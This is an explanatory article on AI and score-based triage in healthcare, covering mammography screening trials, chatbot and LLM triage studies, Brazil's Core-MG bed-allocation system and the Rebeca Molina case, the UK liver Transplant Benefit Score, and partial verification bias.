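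ChestLink's CE mark doesn't settle whether a hospital may use it without a radiologist. British rules on medical radiation require hospitals to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each exposure, and a report with no responsible clinician is hard to reconcile with that requirement. By the end of 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared many programs that flag problems on chest X-rays for a radiologist, but none that issues reports on normal X-rays without one.

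### What the last reader finds

Results from MASAI's first 80,000 women suggest how many cancers a breast screening programme would miss if it removed its remaining radiologist. Among the 39,996 women in the software group, single readers found 36 cancers in women with scores of 1 to 9, about 15% of the 244 cancers found. Thirty of those were in women who scored 8 or 9, and six were among the 30,464 women who scored 7 or less. A programme that left examinations with scores of 7 or less unread would avoid reading three-quarters of its examinations and miss those six cancers.

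That is a small loss by the standards of this field, and some screening programmes may decide to accept it. But the radiologists also acted on symptoms the women had reported. Of the 440 women whom single readers recalled, 114 were recalled because they had reported a symptom, such as a lump. Software that scores only the mammogram cannot act on a lump the mammogram doesn't show, so someone would have to check what the women had reported.

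PRAIM's results on cancer detection were in the same direction. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, reading would have fallen by 56.7% and radiologists would still have found 16.7% more cancers than in the comparison group. Screening in the software group would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists had found despite the normal tag.

Those 20 may understate the software's errors, because the tag may have made radiologists less watchful, so that they missed some of the same cancers the software did. Radiologists using the Vara viewer found a cancer in about 1 in 7,700 of the examinations tagged as normal. In the comparison group, where neither radiologist had reported in that viewer, the figure was about 1 in 4,300. The numbers are small and radiologists chose which viewer to use, so this is only weak evidence.

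A Spanish trial has now directly tested leaving some examinations unread. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) applied two strategies in parallel to 31,301 women. One was standard double reading, and in the other no radiologist read the examinations that the software rated as low risk. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that about two-thirds of examinations went unread under the second strategy. The cancer detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but recalls rose by 14.8%, which was above the trial's limit. Some of the time saved on reading would therefore go on further tests.

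Radiologists in the Spanish trial could still find cancers among the examinations the software had cleared, because standard double reading continued. A programme that left cleared examinations unread would lose that check, and with it the quickest way to notice that the software was getting worse. Vara updated its models three times during PRAIM alone. If an update made the software clear more cancers, a remaining reader might catch some of them the same week. Without a reader, the programme would have to wait for women to develop symptoms and for the registry to record their cancers. MASAI published its interval cancer results in January 2026, more than three years after it enrolled its last participant in December 2022.

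## Urgency scores from symptoms, records and referral letters

Software that grades referral letters, emergency records or patients' own descriptions of their symptoms assigns each patient an urgency category, which determines how long they wait. It works from an account that somebody has already shortened. A referral letter contains only what the GP thought to write, whereas mammograms contain much the same kind of information from one woman to the next.

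### From the consultation to the queue

Suppose a 68-year-old woman tells her GP that she gets breathless on the stairs, and mentions on her way out that she fainted after climbing them last week. Breathlessness and fainting on exertion together can be signs of a dangerously narrowed heart valve, which calls for an urgent appointment. The GP, running late, describes the breathlessness in the referral letter but forgets to mention the faint.

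| Stage | Information at that stage |
|---|---|
| The patient's account | Breathless on the stairs for three months; fainted at the top of them last week |
| The GP's letter | "Breathless on exertion for 3 months. Please assess." |
| Findings the software extracts | Breathlessness; on exertion; 3 months |
| Category that sets the queue | Routine |

The software usually first extracts findings from the text, such as symptoms, durations and test results, and then assigns an urgency category. Developers can write rules for the second step or train a model on past letters and the grades clinicians gave them. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do both steps at once and give a reason for its answer.

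Each step can lose information. A program that looks for a fixed list of terms may miss "has to stop halfway up the stairs", and one that handles negatives badly may turn "no chest pain" into chest pain. The category then puts the woman in the same queue as people who are hardly ill. But the worst loss in this example occurs before the software receives the letter, which doesn't mention the faint. A specialist reading it wouldn't know about the faint either, but could telephone and ask. Software can do the equivalent only if its designers let it return a letter as incomplete. It also needs to treat a symptom that the letter doesn't mention as unknown, not absent.

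Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that LLMs were more robust than conventional machine learning when emergency department data were missing or differed from the data used in development. However, a program that always produces a plausible category gives no warning when an important fact is missing.

A program's stated confidence may not help clinicians catch its errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on messages written to contain every fact needed for the right answer. The chatbots underrated 23 emergencies and reported high confidence each time, so a hospital that asked clinicians to check only low-confidence cases would have caught none of them. Overall, 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were high.

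### What GPs' letters leave out

Cardiologists in Waitematā, a health district in Auckland, published an audit of declined GP referrals in December 2025, with proposals for improving referrals. Over 22 months, office staff had recorded 3,505 referrals as declined. The auditors read each patient's record and found that only 3,145 had been declined, so about one label in ten was wrong. They saw this as a reason to be cautious about using AI on such data.

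Some letters also lacked information the cardiologists needed. In 8% of the declined cases, the cardiologists asked for more information, usually an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). Only 29% of the 24 GPs who answered a survey felt confident that they knew what information the cardiologists needed.

Twenty-four patients died within 90 days of a declined referral, four of them too soon after referral for the decision to have mattered. Their letters were often brief, but no different from those of patients who survived. The auditors saw no sign that declining referrals had caused harm, though they did not examine hospital admissions. If specialists could not identify these patients from their letters even in hindsight, software reading the same letters would probably have struggled too.

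The cardiologists proposed replacing free text with structured questions suited to the reason for referral. A form for breathlessness could include a question about fainting, which would have rescued the woman in the example. Forms also make it easier to check later which answers preceded a bad outcome. But a form covers only what its designers thought to include, and a long one takes up more of a GP's time.

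### Past grades as the truth

No reliable overall figure exists for how accurately software grades referral letters. Foley, Hession and colleagues (2026) set out a plan in *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage* for what they expect to be the first systematic review of the question. In February 2026 they found no other such review, finished or under way. Their search covers studies from January 2016 to 5 May 2026, and they expect final results by February 2027.

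The main difficulty is deciding which grade was right, because no test can show whether a letter deserved an appointment within two weeks in the way a biopsy can show whether a mole was cancer. Studies often compare the software's grades with those of the clinicians who graded the letters, or of a panel that graded them again. The review will therefore report how closely software agrees with each study's own standard, and Foley and colleagues warn that the same percentage agreement can mean different things in different studies.

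A study that scores software by how well it matches clinicians' past grades cannot show that the software is safer than the clinicians, even when it is. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 old letters, 100 of them for patients who needed urgent care, and its clinicians graded 80 of those 100 as urgent and 20 as routine. Software that copied every grade would get a perfect score while missing the same 20 patients. Better software that graded all 100 as urgent would get a lower score, because the study would count those 20 as false alarms.

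Clinicians' grades are often wrong or inconsistent. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which about a third of high-urgency patients got the wrong triage level. In Waitematā, the share of referrals that individual cardiologists declined ranged from 14% to 47%. Some cardiologists may have received weaker referrals than others, but a model trained on their decisions would also learn their habits.

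Past grades can also reflect how full the clinic was, as in New Zealand. A model trained on grades from an overloaded year would learn that year's cut-off as a medical standard and keep applying it after the hospital hired more specialists.

A panel that grades referral letters without seeing the software's answers can reduce individual error, and the review by Foley and colleagues will record which studies used one. They expect most studies to have tested software only on data from the setting where it was developed. They plan to pool results only if at least three studies are similar enough.

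Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that six LLMs chose the right urgency 89% of the time. But half of the 50 invented cases needed immediate emergency care, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%. The models recognised emergencies well but more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home, which is the distinction that matters most to a service deciding whether to accept or return a referral.

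### Moving patients up or down

At Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, referrals used to arrive by fax, and staff processed them by hand. *Mayo Clinic triages patient referrals with AI*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a tool that now summarises the documents and flags urgent cases so care teams can contact those patients sooner. Staff check the summaries for accuracy. The article gives no figures on how many urgent referrals the tool misses.

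A missed case does less harm when software can only move patients up the queue. Suppose 100 letters are waiting and staff read 20 a day. If the software moves 10 to the front, every other letter falls by at most 10 places, so staff still read an urgent letter that the software failed to flag, at most half a day later than they otherwise would have.

If the software instead marks 30 letters as routine and staff don't read them, an urgent patient among the 30 could wait months. The software might make the same number of mistakes in both arrangements, so accuracy figures alone are not enough to judge whether a tool is safe to use.

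But moving some patients up can delay others. If the software flags 40 of the 100 letters, the other 60 can fall two days behind, and newly flagged letters may keep overtaking them. Staff may also read unflagged letters less carefully, as German radiologists may have done with mammograms tagged as normal.

### Chatbots that advise the public

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health version of its chatbot, in January 2026. It gives advice to the public and doesn't control any hospital's queue, but a person it wrongly reassures may never ask for a referral.

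Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. They used 60 scenarios from 21 specialties, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety*. Doctors set the correct urgency for each scenario, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The team ran each scenario in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race, gender and access to care, for a total of 960 interactions.

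The chatbot handled clear emergencies such as strokes well, but it underestimated the urgency of more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting. Ramaswamy told Fox News that it also overestimated the urgency of about two-thirds of mild cases (*ChatGPT could miss your serious medical emergency, new study suggests*). Such overestimates can fill emergency departments with people who don't need emergency care.

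Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that the 51.6% figure for missed emergencies represents 33 of 64 answers, all from four scenarios in 16 versions each. Two scenarios described asthma attacks and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, so the figure reflects how the chatbot handled asthma more than how it handled emergencies in general.

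The same team then ran one version of all 60 scenarios through six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region. The original test required a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now) and did not allow clarifying questions. The retest varied the wording of the scenario and the form of the answer. The table shows the results for the four emergency scenarios.

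| Wording of the scenario | Form of the answer | Under-triage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, as in the original test | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Letter | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50.0% |

When the models answered patients' messages in free text, the advice counted as under-triage was to be seen the same day. In one ketoacidosis scenario, the models' advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or couldn't be checked. Two LLM judges rated much of this advice as C, a doctor's appointment within 24 to 48 hours.

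The format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with the team's own asthma case, three models chose the emergency option in 0% to 24% of answers when they had to give a letter, and in 100% when they could write freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the 51.6% does not estimate how often such chatbots fail in ordinary use.

That conclusion is sound, but the retest doesn't show that chatbots are safe. In the symptoms-only asthma scenario, the models chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 answers in the original format and in none of 12 free-text answers to a patient's message. One doctor who reviewed the retest thought the emergency label was too strict for this scenario, but the original panel had judged otherwise. People at home also get free-text answers, the format with the highest measured rate. Advice to go in "if your ketones are high" works only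 for someone who can test them and then acts on the result.

In real use the patient can reply, and the chatbot can revise its advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for a test in which researchers script the patient's replies and score the advice at the end of the conversation.

### A label that lowers a patient's priority

In an emergency department, extra information in a patient's record can make an LLM's ranking worse. Jarrett and colleagues tested this in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization* (2026), using records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts. They paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. They then asked three open-source LLMs which patient should go first (UT Southwestern, *Artificial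 intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases*, 2026).

When given neutral clinical information, all three models picked, well over half the time, the patient who later deteriorated. The researchers then added a single detail to that patient's record and asked again, making 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. According to Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, a history of frequent emergency visits switched the model's choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The effect varied considerably between models.

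Stigmatizing phrases caused more harmful switches than neutral ones in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But some of the paired phrases also differ in meaning. One pair was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which describe patients in different medical states. Part of the difference could therefore come from the facts rather than the tone, although recent heroin use is not a good reason to make a patient wait longer.

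The study's main strength is that it tested the models against patients' outcomes. UCSF's *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (2024) describes an earlier test of GPT-4 that used 10,000 pairs of patients but took nurses' urgency scores as the standard. If nurses underrate the urgency of frequent visitors, a model that does the same would score better on such a test. Outcomes are an imperfect standard too, since prompt treatment may have stopped some very ill patients from deteriorating.

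Adding race, language or insurance status did not cause consistent harm in Jarrett's study. But Lee and colleagues reported bias when they varied patients' sex and race in emergency records, so a hospital would need to test the model it planned to use. Jarrett's experiment also compared patients two at a time, whereas a triage nurse has to prioritize a whole waiting room, and it did not test a system in live use.

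### An aid for triage nurses

In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, Taylor and colleagues evaluated a tool called TriageGO in working emergency departments. TriageGO recommends an urgency level to the triage nurse, who makes the decision. It is not an LLM, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?*, a press account of the study. Developers writing in ACEP Now explain that such programs estimate a patient's risk from past patients' records and can show the reasons for the estimate.

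Nurses using the tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster, according to Xi's (2026) summary in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*. This arrangement avoids some of the problems with referral letters. The nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating even if the form has no box for it, and can immediately ask about a missing symptom. Patients given a low rating also stay in the waiting room, where staff can notice if their condition changes.

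This is better evidence than a test on invented cases, but the tool was introduced in busy departments, where staffing and patient numbers may have changed at the same time. Some of the tool's evaluators also have a commercial interest in it. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic evaluation that Taylor also co-wrote, lists three authors as affiliated with Danaher, the parent company of the tool's seller.

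According to ACEP Now, hospitals can also adjust such programs to their own resources and operational goals. This helps them run their departments, but it means two equally ill patients could get different urgency levels because one hospital has fewer beds. Faster average patient flow also doesn't show what happened to patients whom nurses rated less urgent with the tool than they would have without it.

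## Ranking patients for intensive care beds and donor livers

Health services often allocate intensive care beds and donor livers by a ranking rule, which gives the next bed or liver to the patient with the highest score. Unlike a triage nurse, the people who allocate them usually can't see the waiting patients, some of whom die before their turn comes.

### How long a ranked patient waits

Suppose a region's hospitals free ten intensive care beds a day, and a woman with a score of 6.8 has 12 patients ahead of her. Six new patients who outrank her arrive each day and take six of the beds. The other four go to people already ahead of her, so she reaches the front after about three days. Her wait in days is roughly

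*B* / (*c* − *a*)

where *B* is the number of patients already ahead of her, *c* is the number of beds freed each day and *a* is the number of new patients a day who outrank her. If nine such patients arrive each day instead of six, she waits 12 days. If ten or more arrive, she never reaches the front unless her score rises, although no one has refused her a bed.

When beds are scarce, a small scoring error can add many days to a patient's wait. Suppose ten beds open each day, and a patient is scored 6.8 when her condition warrants 7.5. At 6.8, she starts with 12 people ahead of her and nine new patients outrank her each day, so she waits 12 days. With the correct score, she would start with nine people ahead of her and only seven new patients would outrank her each day, so she would get a bed in three days. A ranking rule gives a bed to a patient scored 6.9 before one scored 6.8, though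 few doctors would claim to see a difference between them.

The main protection for a patient low on the list is that her score should rise as she gets sicker, and in intensive care it has to rise within hours.

### A new bed system in Minas Gerais

Minas Gerais, a state in southeastern Brazil, has 853 municipalities. Starting in 2006, 13 regional centres matched patients to hospital beds using a system called SUSfácil, according to the state government's news service, Agência Minas. When the government announced a replacement in October 2025, the technical requirements were still being gathered. The new system, Core-MG, went live about seven months later and moved bed allocation to a single centre in the state capital, Belo Horizonte.

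The newspaper Estado de Minas reports that a university laboratory developed the system and that it uses AI. It is unclear how much the AI contributes to a patient's score. In *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma* (Agência Minas, 19 June 2026), the state describes a process that could run largely on fixed rules. Hospital staff fill in required fields about the patient, which the software uses to produce priority indicators and a first classification. The state says a regulating doctor, who approves transfers remotely, then reassesses every request, considering how severe the patient's condition is and which suitable beds are free.

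State prosecutors went to court to stop the change, arguing that the government had bypassed normal software contracting and open competition, that it should have introduced the system gradually, and that patient data already in SUSfácil could not be transferred automatically. In May 2026 Judge Wenderson de Souza Lima suspended the new system and ordered the state to reactivate SUSfácil immediately. He found that the abrupt change violated principles of public administration, including continuity of service. According to Estado de Minas, the ruling was not based on whether the software scored patients correctly.

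Core-MG nevertheless launched on 19 May, according to Agência Minas' *Governo de Minas avança na modernização digital da regulação de leitos*, and by 19 June the state was publishing results from a full month of operation. Neither announcement mentions the court order, so it is unclear whether a higher court lifted it or the state went ahead despite it.

On 9 June the city of Juiz de Fora, whose hospitals treat patients from across the state's southeast, filed its own lawsuit. According to *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* (2026), the city said poor data migration had made queues harder to manage. Its health secretary said that more than 700 patients from elsewhere had arrived within days outside the usual referral system. The state declined to comment on a pending case.

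### The death of Rebeca Molina

Rebeca Cardoso Tenente Molina, a 32-year-old psychologist, entered hospital on 2 June with what doctors believed were gallstones. Gizmodo's *Family Blames AI Hospital System After Woman Dies Waiting for ICU Bed*, which draws on the Brazilian news programme MG1, reports that her condition quickly deteriorated in a hospital in the small town of São João Nepomuceno. Her family went to court to seek a faster transfer. After about five days she reached an intensive care unit some 300 kilometres away, where she died within hours. The recorded cause of death is septic shock, and doctors were still investigating whether another condition, such as botulism, had contributed.

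Core-MG's role in these events is disputed, though the events themselves are not. Molina's twin sister, Sâmela Cardoso Tenente Furtado, who is also the family's lawyer, told MG1 that Molina should have scored 10 but that the system would accept only 6.8. In a longer account in IBTimes UK, she says that patients with an 8 or even a 6.9 would go ahead of Molina, and that the system would not raise the severity as new test results came in. She also says the treating doctors had lost the power to decide whether a patient was gravely ill. IBTimes UK reports that the family is now suing over the death, whereas Gizmodo mentions only the earlier attempt to speed up the transfer.

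The state health department told MG1 that staff had registered Molina immediately and that the choice of bed depended on her clinical needs, availability and distance. It said Core-MG had not fundamentally changed the criteria for care or the search for beds. *Brazil*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, also reports that the department denied the system had harmed her and said doctors still supervised the allocation.

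Both accounts could be partly true. A regulating doctor may have reviewed Molina's request but relied on an outdated severity score. Or the score may have been too low without causing the delay, if no suitable bed was free in the state. To blame the score for the delay, an investigator would have to show that it was wrong given the information available at the time, and that the correct score would have got her a bed sooner. Whether an earlier bed would have saved her is a separate medical question, which may depend on what made her ill.

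The state advertises that requests can be traced as one of Core-MG's advantages, so its records should show when each test result arrived, what happened to the score, who reviewed it, and which patients got beds in those five days. Until someone independent examines those records, the claims that the score was 6.8 and that the system would not raise it remain the family's allegations.

Another death also raised questions about the system. *PJF move ação civil pública contra nova central estadual de regulação* (Zanella, 2026) reports that a mother of twins from the town of Mar de Espanha died during a search for a neurological intensive care bed. Her death does not show that Core-MG delayed her either, since patients also died waiting for beds under the old system.

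### The July hearing

The state legislature's human rights committee held a hearing on Core-MG on 1 July. Complaints collected beforehand included vacancies that disappeared from the system and patients sent to distant towns, according to *Audiência debate impactos do novo sistema de regulação da saúde* (2026). Airton Carlos da Silva, a regulating doctor who used to coordinate SUSfácil in the Belo Horizonte area, said that regulating doctors had no part in developing the software and got too little training. He also said that some patients had gone to hospitals not equipped to treat them. The state health council had proposed starting in regions with lower demand, which would have exposed such faults while fewer patients were at risk, but the health department did not follow its advice.

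The most serious complaint came from Josely Ramos Pontes, a health prosecutor, who said prosecutors could not see certain indicators, including the number of patients who had died while waiting for a hospital place. Without that number, nobody outside the department can check whether the ranking leaves the right people waiting.

Prosecutors had not had full access to the old system either. Under an agreement with their office, MPMG, they could look up a patient in SUSfácil by registration number, or by the patient's name and the mother's name. That would help them investigate a known case such as Molina's, but not find unreported cases.

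Poliana Lopes, the deputy health secretary, defended the system and promised to look into the prosecutors' reports. She acknowledged that staff without a university-level qualification had at some point worked on bed regulation, though she said this was not the department's current model. A doctor may therefore not always have reassessed every request.

### Why 36% fewer deaths does not settle it

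On 19 June, the state had reported that deaths in Core-MG's first month were 36% lower than in the same period a year earlier, when SUSfácil was in use. It also reported that the average wait had fallen, even though requests had risen from about 2,500 a day to 4,500.

The announcement doesn't give the number of deaths, which matters because chance alone could explain a fall from 25 to 16 but not one from 250 to 160. It also doesn't define which deaths count. If the figure covers only patients who died in the queue, it leaves out Molina, who died after her transfer. It may also leave out patients who gave up on the queue, such as some of the 700 who reached Juiz de Fora by another route, and patients whose records were lost in the move from SUSfácil.

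Other changes between the two periods may also have affected deaths. Lopes told the July hearing that the state had increased its intensive care beds by 30% in recent years, and any beds added since mid-2025 would reduce deaths under either system. Comparing the same weeks of the year accounts for normal seasonal variation, but not for an unusually bad winter of flu. But the rise in requests supports the state's case if the extra patients were as ill as the rest, because more deaths would otherwise have been expected.

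The fall in the average wait would also be misleading if the extra patients were less ill. Suppose 10 gravely ill patients wait five days each and 20 less ill patients wait one day each, for an average of 2.3 days. The next month, 10 gravely ill patients wait six days each and 50 less ill patients wait one day each. The average falls to 1.8 days, even though the sickest patients wait longer.

The state's early figures are also consistent with a growing queue. In the first days of Core-MG, requests rose by 17.6% to 3,013 a day, but admissions arranged through the system rose by only 6.1%, to 2,047. The daily gap grew from 633 to 966, though some of the requests may have been duplicates or for patients who no longer needed a bed. At 2,047 a day, the system would have arranged about 63,000 admissions in a month, so the "more than 120,000" people in the June announcement probably include many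 who had not been admitted. Agência Minas, reporting the health secretary's presentation to legislators, describes them as patients whom the system had followed.

In late August Folha da Manhã, a regional newspaper, asked four municipalities how the system was working. They reported progress, mainly in communication with the state centre, but said that gravely ill patients, orthopaedic cases and people needing more complex care still faced long waits. Four municipalities are a small sample, and they have their own disputes with the state, but their account is consistent with a shorter average wait and no improvement for the sickest patients. A convincing test would be to follow every patient for a fixed period after the request, whether or not they got a bed, and compare deaths among equally ill patients under the two systems.

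### The Transplant Benefit Score

The United Kingdom's method of allocating livers is far better documented than Core-MG. In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the country's organ donation service, introduced a national ranking of patients for most livers donated by adults after brain death. Before then, a liver usually went first to the transplant centre serving the donor's area, which chose the patient. Under the national scheme, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for eligible patients across the country each time such a liver becomes available. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

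The score is the patient's predicted survival with a transplant minus predicted survival without one, counting only the next five years. Let *T*(*t*) be the patient's chance of being alive *t* years from now with the transplant, and *W*(*t*) the chance without it. Then

score = ∫₀⁵ *T*(*t*) d*t* − ∫₀⁵ *W*(*t*) d*t*

Each integral is the expected number of years the patient will live out of the next five. A patient certain to survive all five years would get 5, and one with an even chance of dying immediately or surviving all five would get 2.5.

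The invented example below compares two patients waiting for the same liver. The lower rows show the years the score would count if it had no time limit.

| | 30-year-old | 60-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Years alive out of the next five, without one | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Score | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Total years of life left, with a transplant | 35 | 14 |
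| Total years of life left, without one | 9 | 2 |
| Lifetime gain | 26 | 12 |

The 60-year-old gets the liver, although the 30-year-old would gain more than twice as many years over a lifetime. The 30-year-old is already expected to live four of the next five years without a transplant, so even a perfect operation could add only one year to the score. The 30-year-old would move ahead only if their expected survival without a transplant fell.

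But the lifetime figures compare having a transplant now with never having one. If the 30-year-old can safely wait a year and then get a liver, missing this one does little harm, whereas the 60-year-old may be dead by then. The five-year limit is therefore easier to defend if younger patients' scores rise in time for them to get a transplant. Whether they do depends on how ill these patients have to become first and how well the model predicts their survival without a transplant.

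### Younger patients and people with liver cancer

Attia and colleagues examined the effect of age in a 2024 study in The Lancet Healthy Longevity. They used the ages and blood results of 1,808 patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit, with synthetic data for the score's other inputs. Patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 had the same median severity of liver disease, 56 on a standard measure. Yet the older patients' median score was 1,317 days of benefit, compared with 706 for the younger ones.

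Nearly all of that gap came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. The model predicted that both groups would live about 1,600 of a possible 1,826 days with a transplant, because it counted only the first five years and so left out most of the extra time a younger person would live. Some older patients could score high enough to expect a liver when their disease was below the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients had to become severely ill first.

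Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, went further in a 2023 Financial Times investigation, saying that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. The Edinburgh results support the view that younger patients are at a disadvantage, but not that they can never get priority. The results also come from a model of one unit's patients, not from records of who received livers.

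If older patients do die sooner than younger patients with equally severe disease, as the model predicts, some of their advantage is deserved. But the model's developers only had data from patients on the waiting list, and once a patient gets a transplant, nobody can observe how long they would have lived without it. The sickest patients tend to get transplants soonest, so the model has to estimate the missing part of their survival. Attia and colleagues name short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data as possible sources of error.

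The transplant service defends the scheme mainly by citing its effect on deaths. Allen and colleagues, who include the service's statisticians, reported in the Journal of Hepatology in 2024 that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplantation did not get worse. Attia and colleagues accept that the scheme reduced short-term deaths on the list and evened out death rates between age groups. Younger patients had apparently been less likely to die waiting under the old arrangements, so moving livers towards older patients corrected that inequality but gave younger patients grounds for complaint.

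This is also a before-and-after comparison, so improvements in liver care could explain part of the result. It is still much stronger evidence than the Minas Gerais figure, because the researchers published their methods, used a national registry, covered two years and reported what happened after transplantation. But deaths on the waiting list are a short-term measure and cannot show whether the scheme saves the most years of life.

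Arvind Narayanan and colleagues argued in a 2024 essay that extending the score's time limit would count more of the benefit to younger patients. But it would also require predictions from much older data, because developers can only learn how patients fare 15 years after a transplant by studying people who had one at least 15 years ago, when treatment was different. A lifetime score could also rank a dying 60-year-old below a series of younger patients who could have waited.

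People with liver cancer may have livers that still work fairly well, so blood tests can make them look safe to leave on the list even though the tumour may grow until a transplant can no longer cure them. In a 2023 letter to The Lancet, Attia and colleagues called some of the score's results implausible because adding cancer to a patient's details could increase the predicted survival without a transplant. A likely explanation is that surgeons list cancer patients who are otherwise fairly well, so in past data cancer goes along with a healthier liver. Even if that pattern is real, it can give the wrong answer about whether a tumour makes a particular patient safer.

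### When a doctor disputes the score

In both systems, a doctor's first remedy is to enter new information. A British transplant team can submit fresh blood results, which will change the patient's score for the next liver. This helps if the old results were out of date, but not if the team thinks the formula scores a 30-year-old too low. In Minas Gerais, Molina's family says even new results did not raise her severity rating.

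According to the state, the regulating doctor in Minas Gerais can depart from the software's classification. This is potentially a stronger remedy than any in the British ranking, where a surgeon who disagrees with the score cannot move a patient up the list for a particular liver. But the regulating doctor is in Belo Horizonte and relies on what the hospital has entered, so the remedy works only if the doctor at the bedside can reach the regulating doctor and be believed. The improved communication that the four municipalities reported in August may therefore matter as much as any change to the software.

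British transplant teams have more discretion over livers that are not allocated by the national ranking. Many livers from donors who die when their heart stops go to a transplant centre, which chooses the recipient. A surgeon can then offer one to a young patient or a cancer patient who is still waiting because of a low national score. These livers carry a higher risk of complications, which the patient may have to accept because of that score. Patients whose livers fail suddenly go on a separate super-urgent list, but those with long-standing disease generally do not qualify.

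The United States has a more direct remedy. It ranks liver patients mainly by their risk of dying within 90 days, but a transplant programme can ask a national review board for extra points when that risk understates a patient's need. Liver cancer is a common reason for these requests. Specialists from other hospitals judge them, which makes it harder for a programme to inflate its own patients' scores.

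In Minas Gerais, families who can't get a score changed may go to court, as Molina's did. A judge can order a transfer, but the order doesn't help if no bed is free, and an appeal that takes days is little use to someone who needs intensive care within hours. Going to court also favours families who can find a lawyer quickly.

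## Why wrongly excluded patients are hard to count

The health department in Minas Gerais presumably knew how many patients had died in its queue, even though prosecutors could not see the figure. But when software wrongly clears a patient, often nobody knows, because flagged patients get the confirmatory test and most cleared patients do not. This partial verification leaves misses unrecorded, so a sensitivity calculated from the tested patients is too high.

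### How 95% becomes 99.5%

In the example of 10,000 urgent referrals, the score flagged 570 of the 600 patients with cancer and cleared the other 30. Suppose the hospital finds out whether each flagged patient has cancer. Of the 3,978 cleared patients, it tests only the 40 who come back because their lesion has changed. Three of those 40 have cancer.

| | Tested: cancer | Tested: no cancer | Never tested |
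|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 570 | 5,452 | 0 |
| Cleared | 3 | 37 | 3,938 |

A study of the tested patients would count 573 cancers, 570 of them flagged, and report a sensitivity of 99.5%. The true sensitivity is 95%, because another 27 patients with cancer are in the last column. The study would also report a specificity below 1% instead of 42%, because the score had flagged nearly all the healthy people who were tested.

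Medical researchers have often overlooked this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had the bias without the researchers recognising it. A later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

### Correcting the figure

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It takes the disease rate among the tested patients in each group and applies it to everyone in that group:

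sensitivity = *Ff* / (*Ff* + *Cc*)

Here *F* is the number of flagged patients and *f* is the share of tested flagged patients who have the disease. *C* and *c* are the same figures for cleared patients.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. A scan flags 100 of them, 75 of whom have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 it clears, 40 have a biopsy and five have cancer. Among the biopsied patients, sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%. The correction applies the biopsy cancer rate in each group to the whole group, which gives about 67 cancers among the flagged patients and 50 among the cleared, and a sensitivity of 57%.

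The correction can also make a large difference in real data. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, apply it to 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 had the invasive test that settles the diagnosis, including 44 of the 1,265 with a negative scan. The correction lowers the scan's estimated sensitivity from 97.5% to 81.9% (95% confidence interval 68% to 93%).

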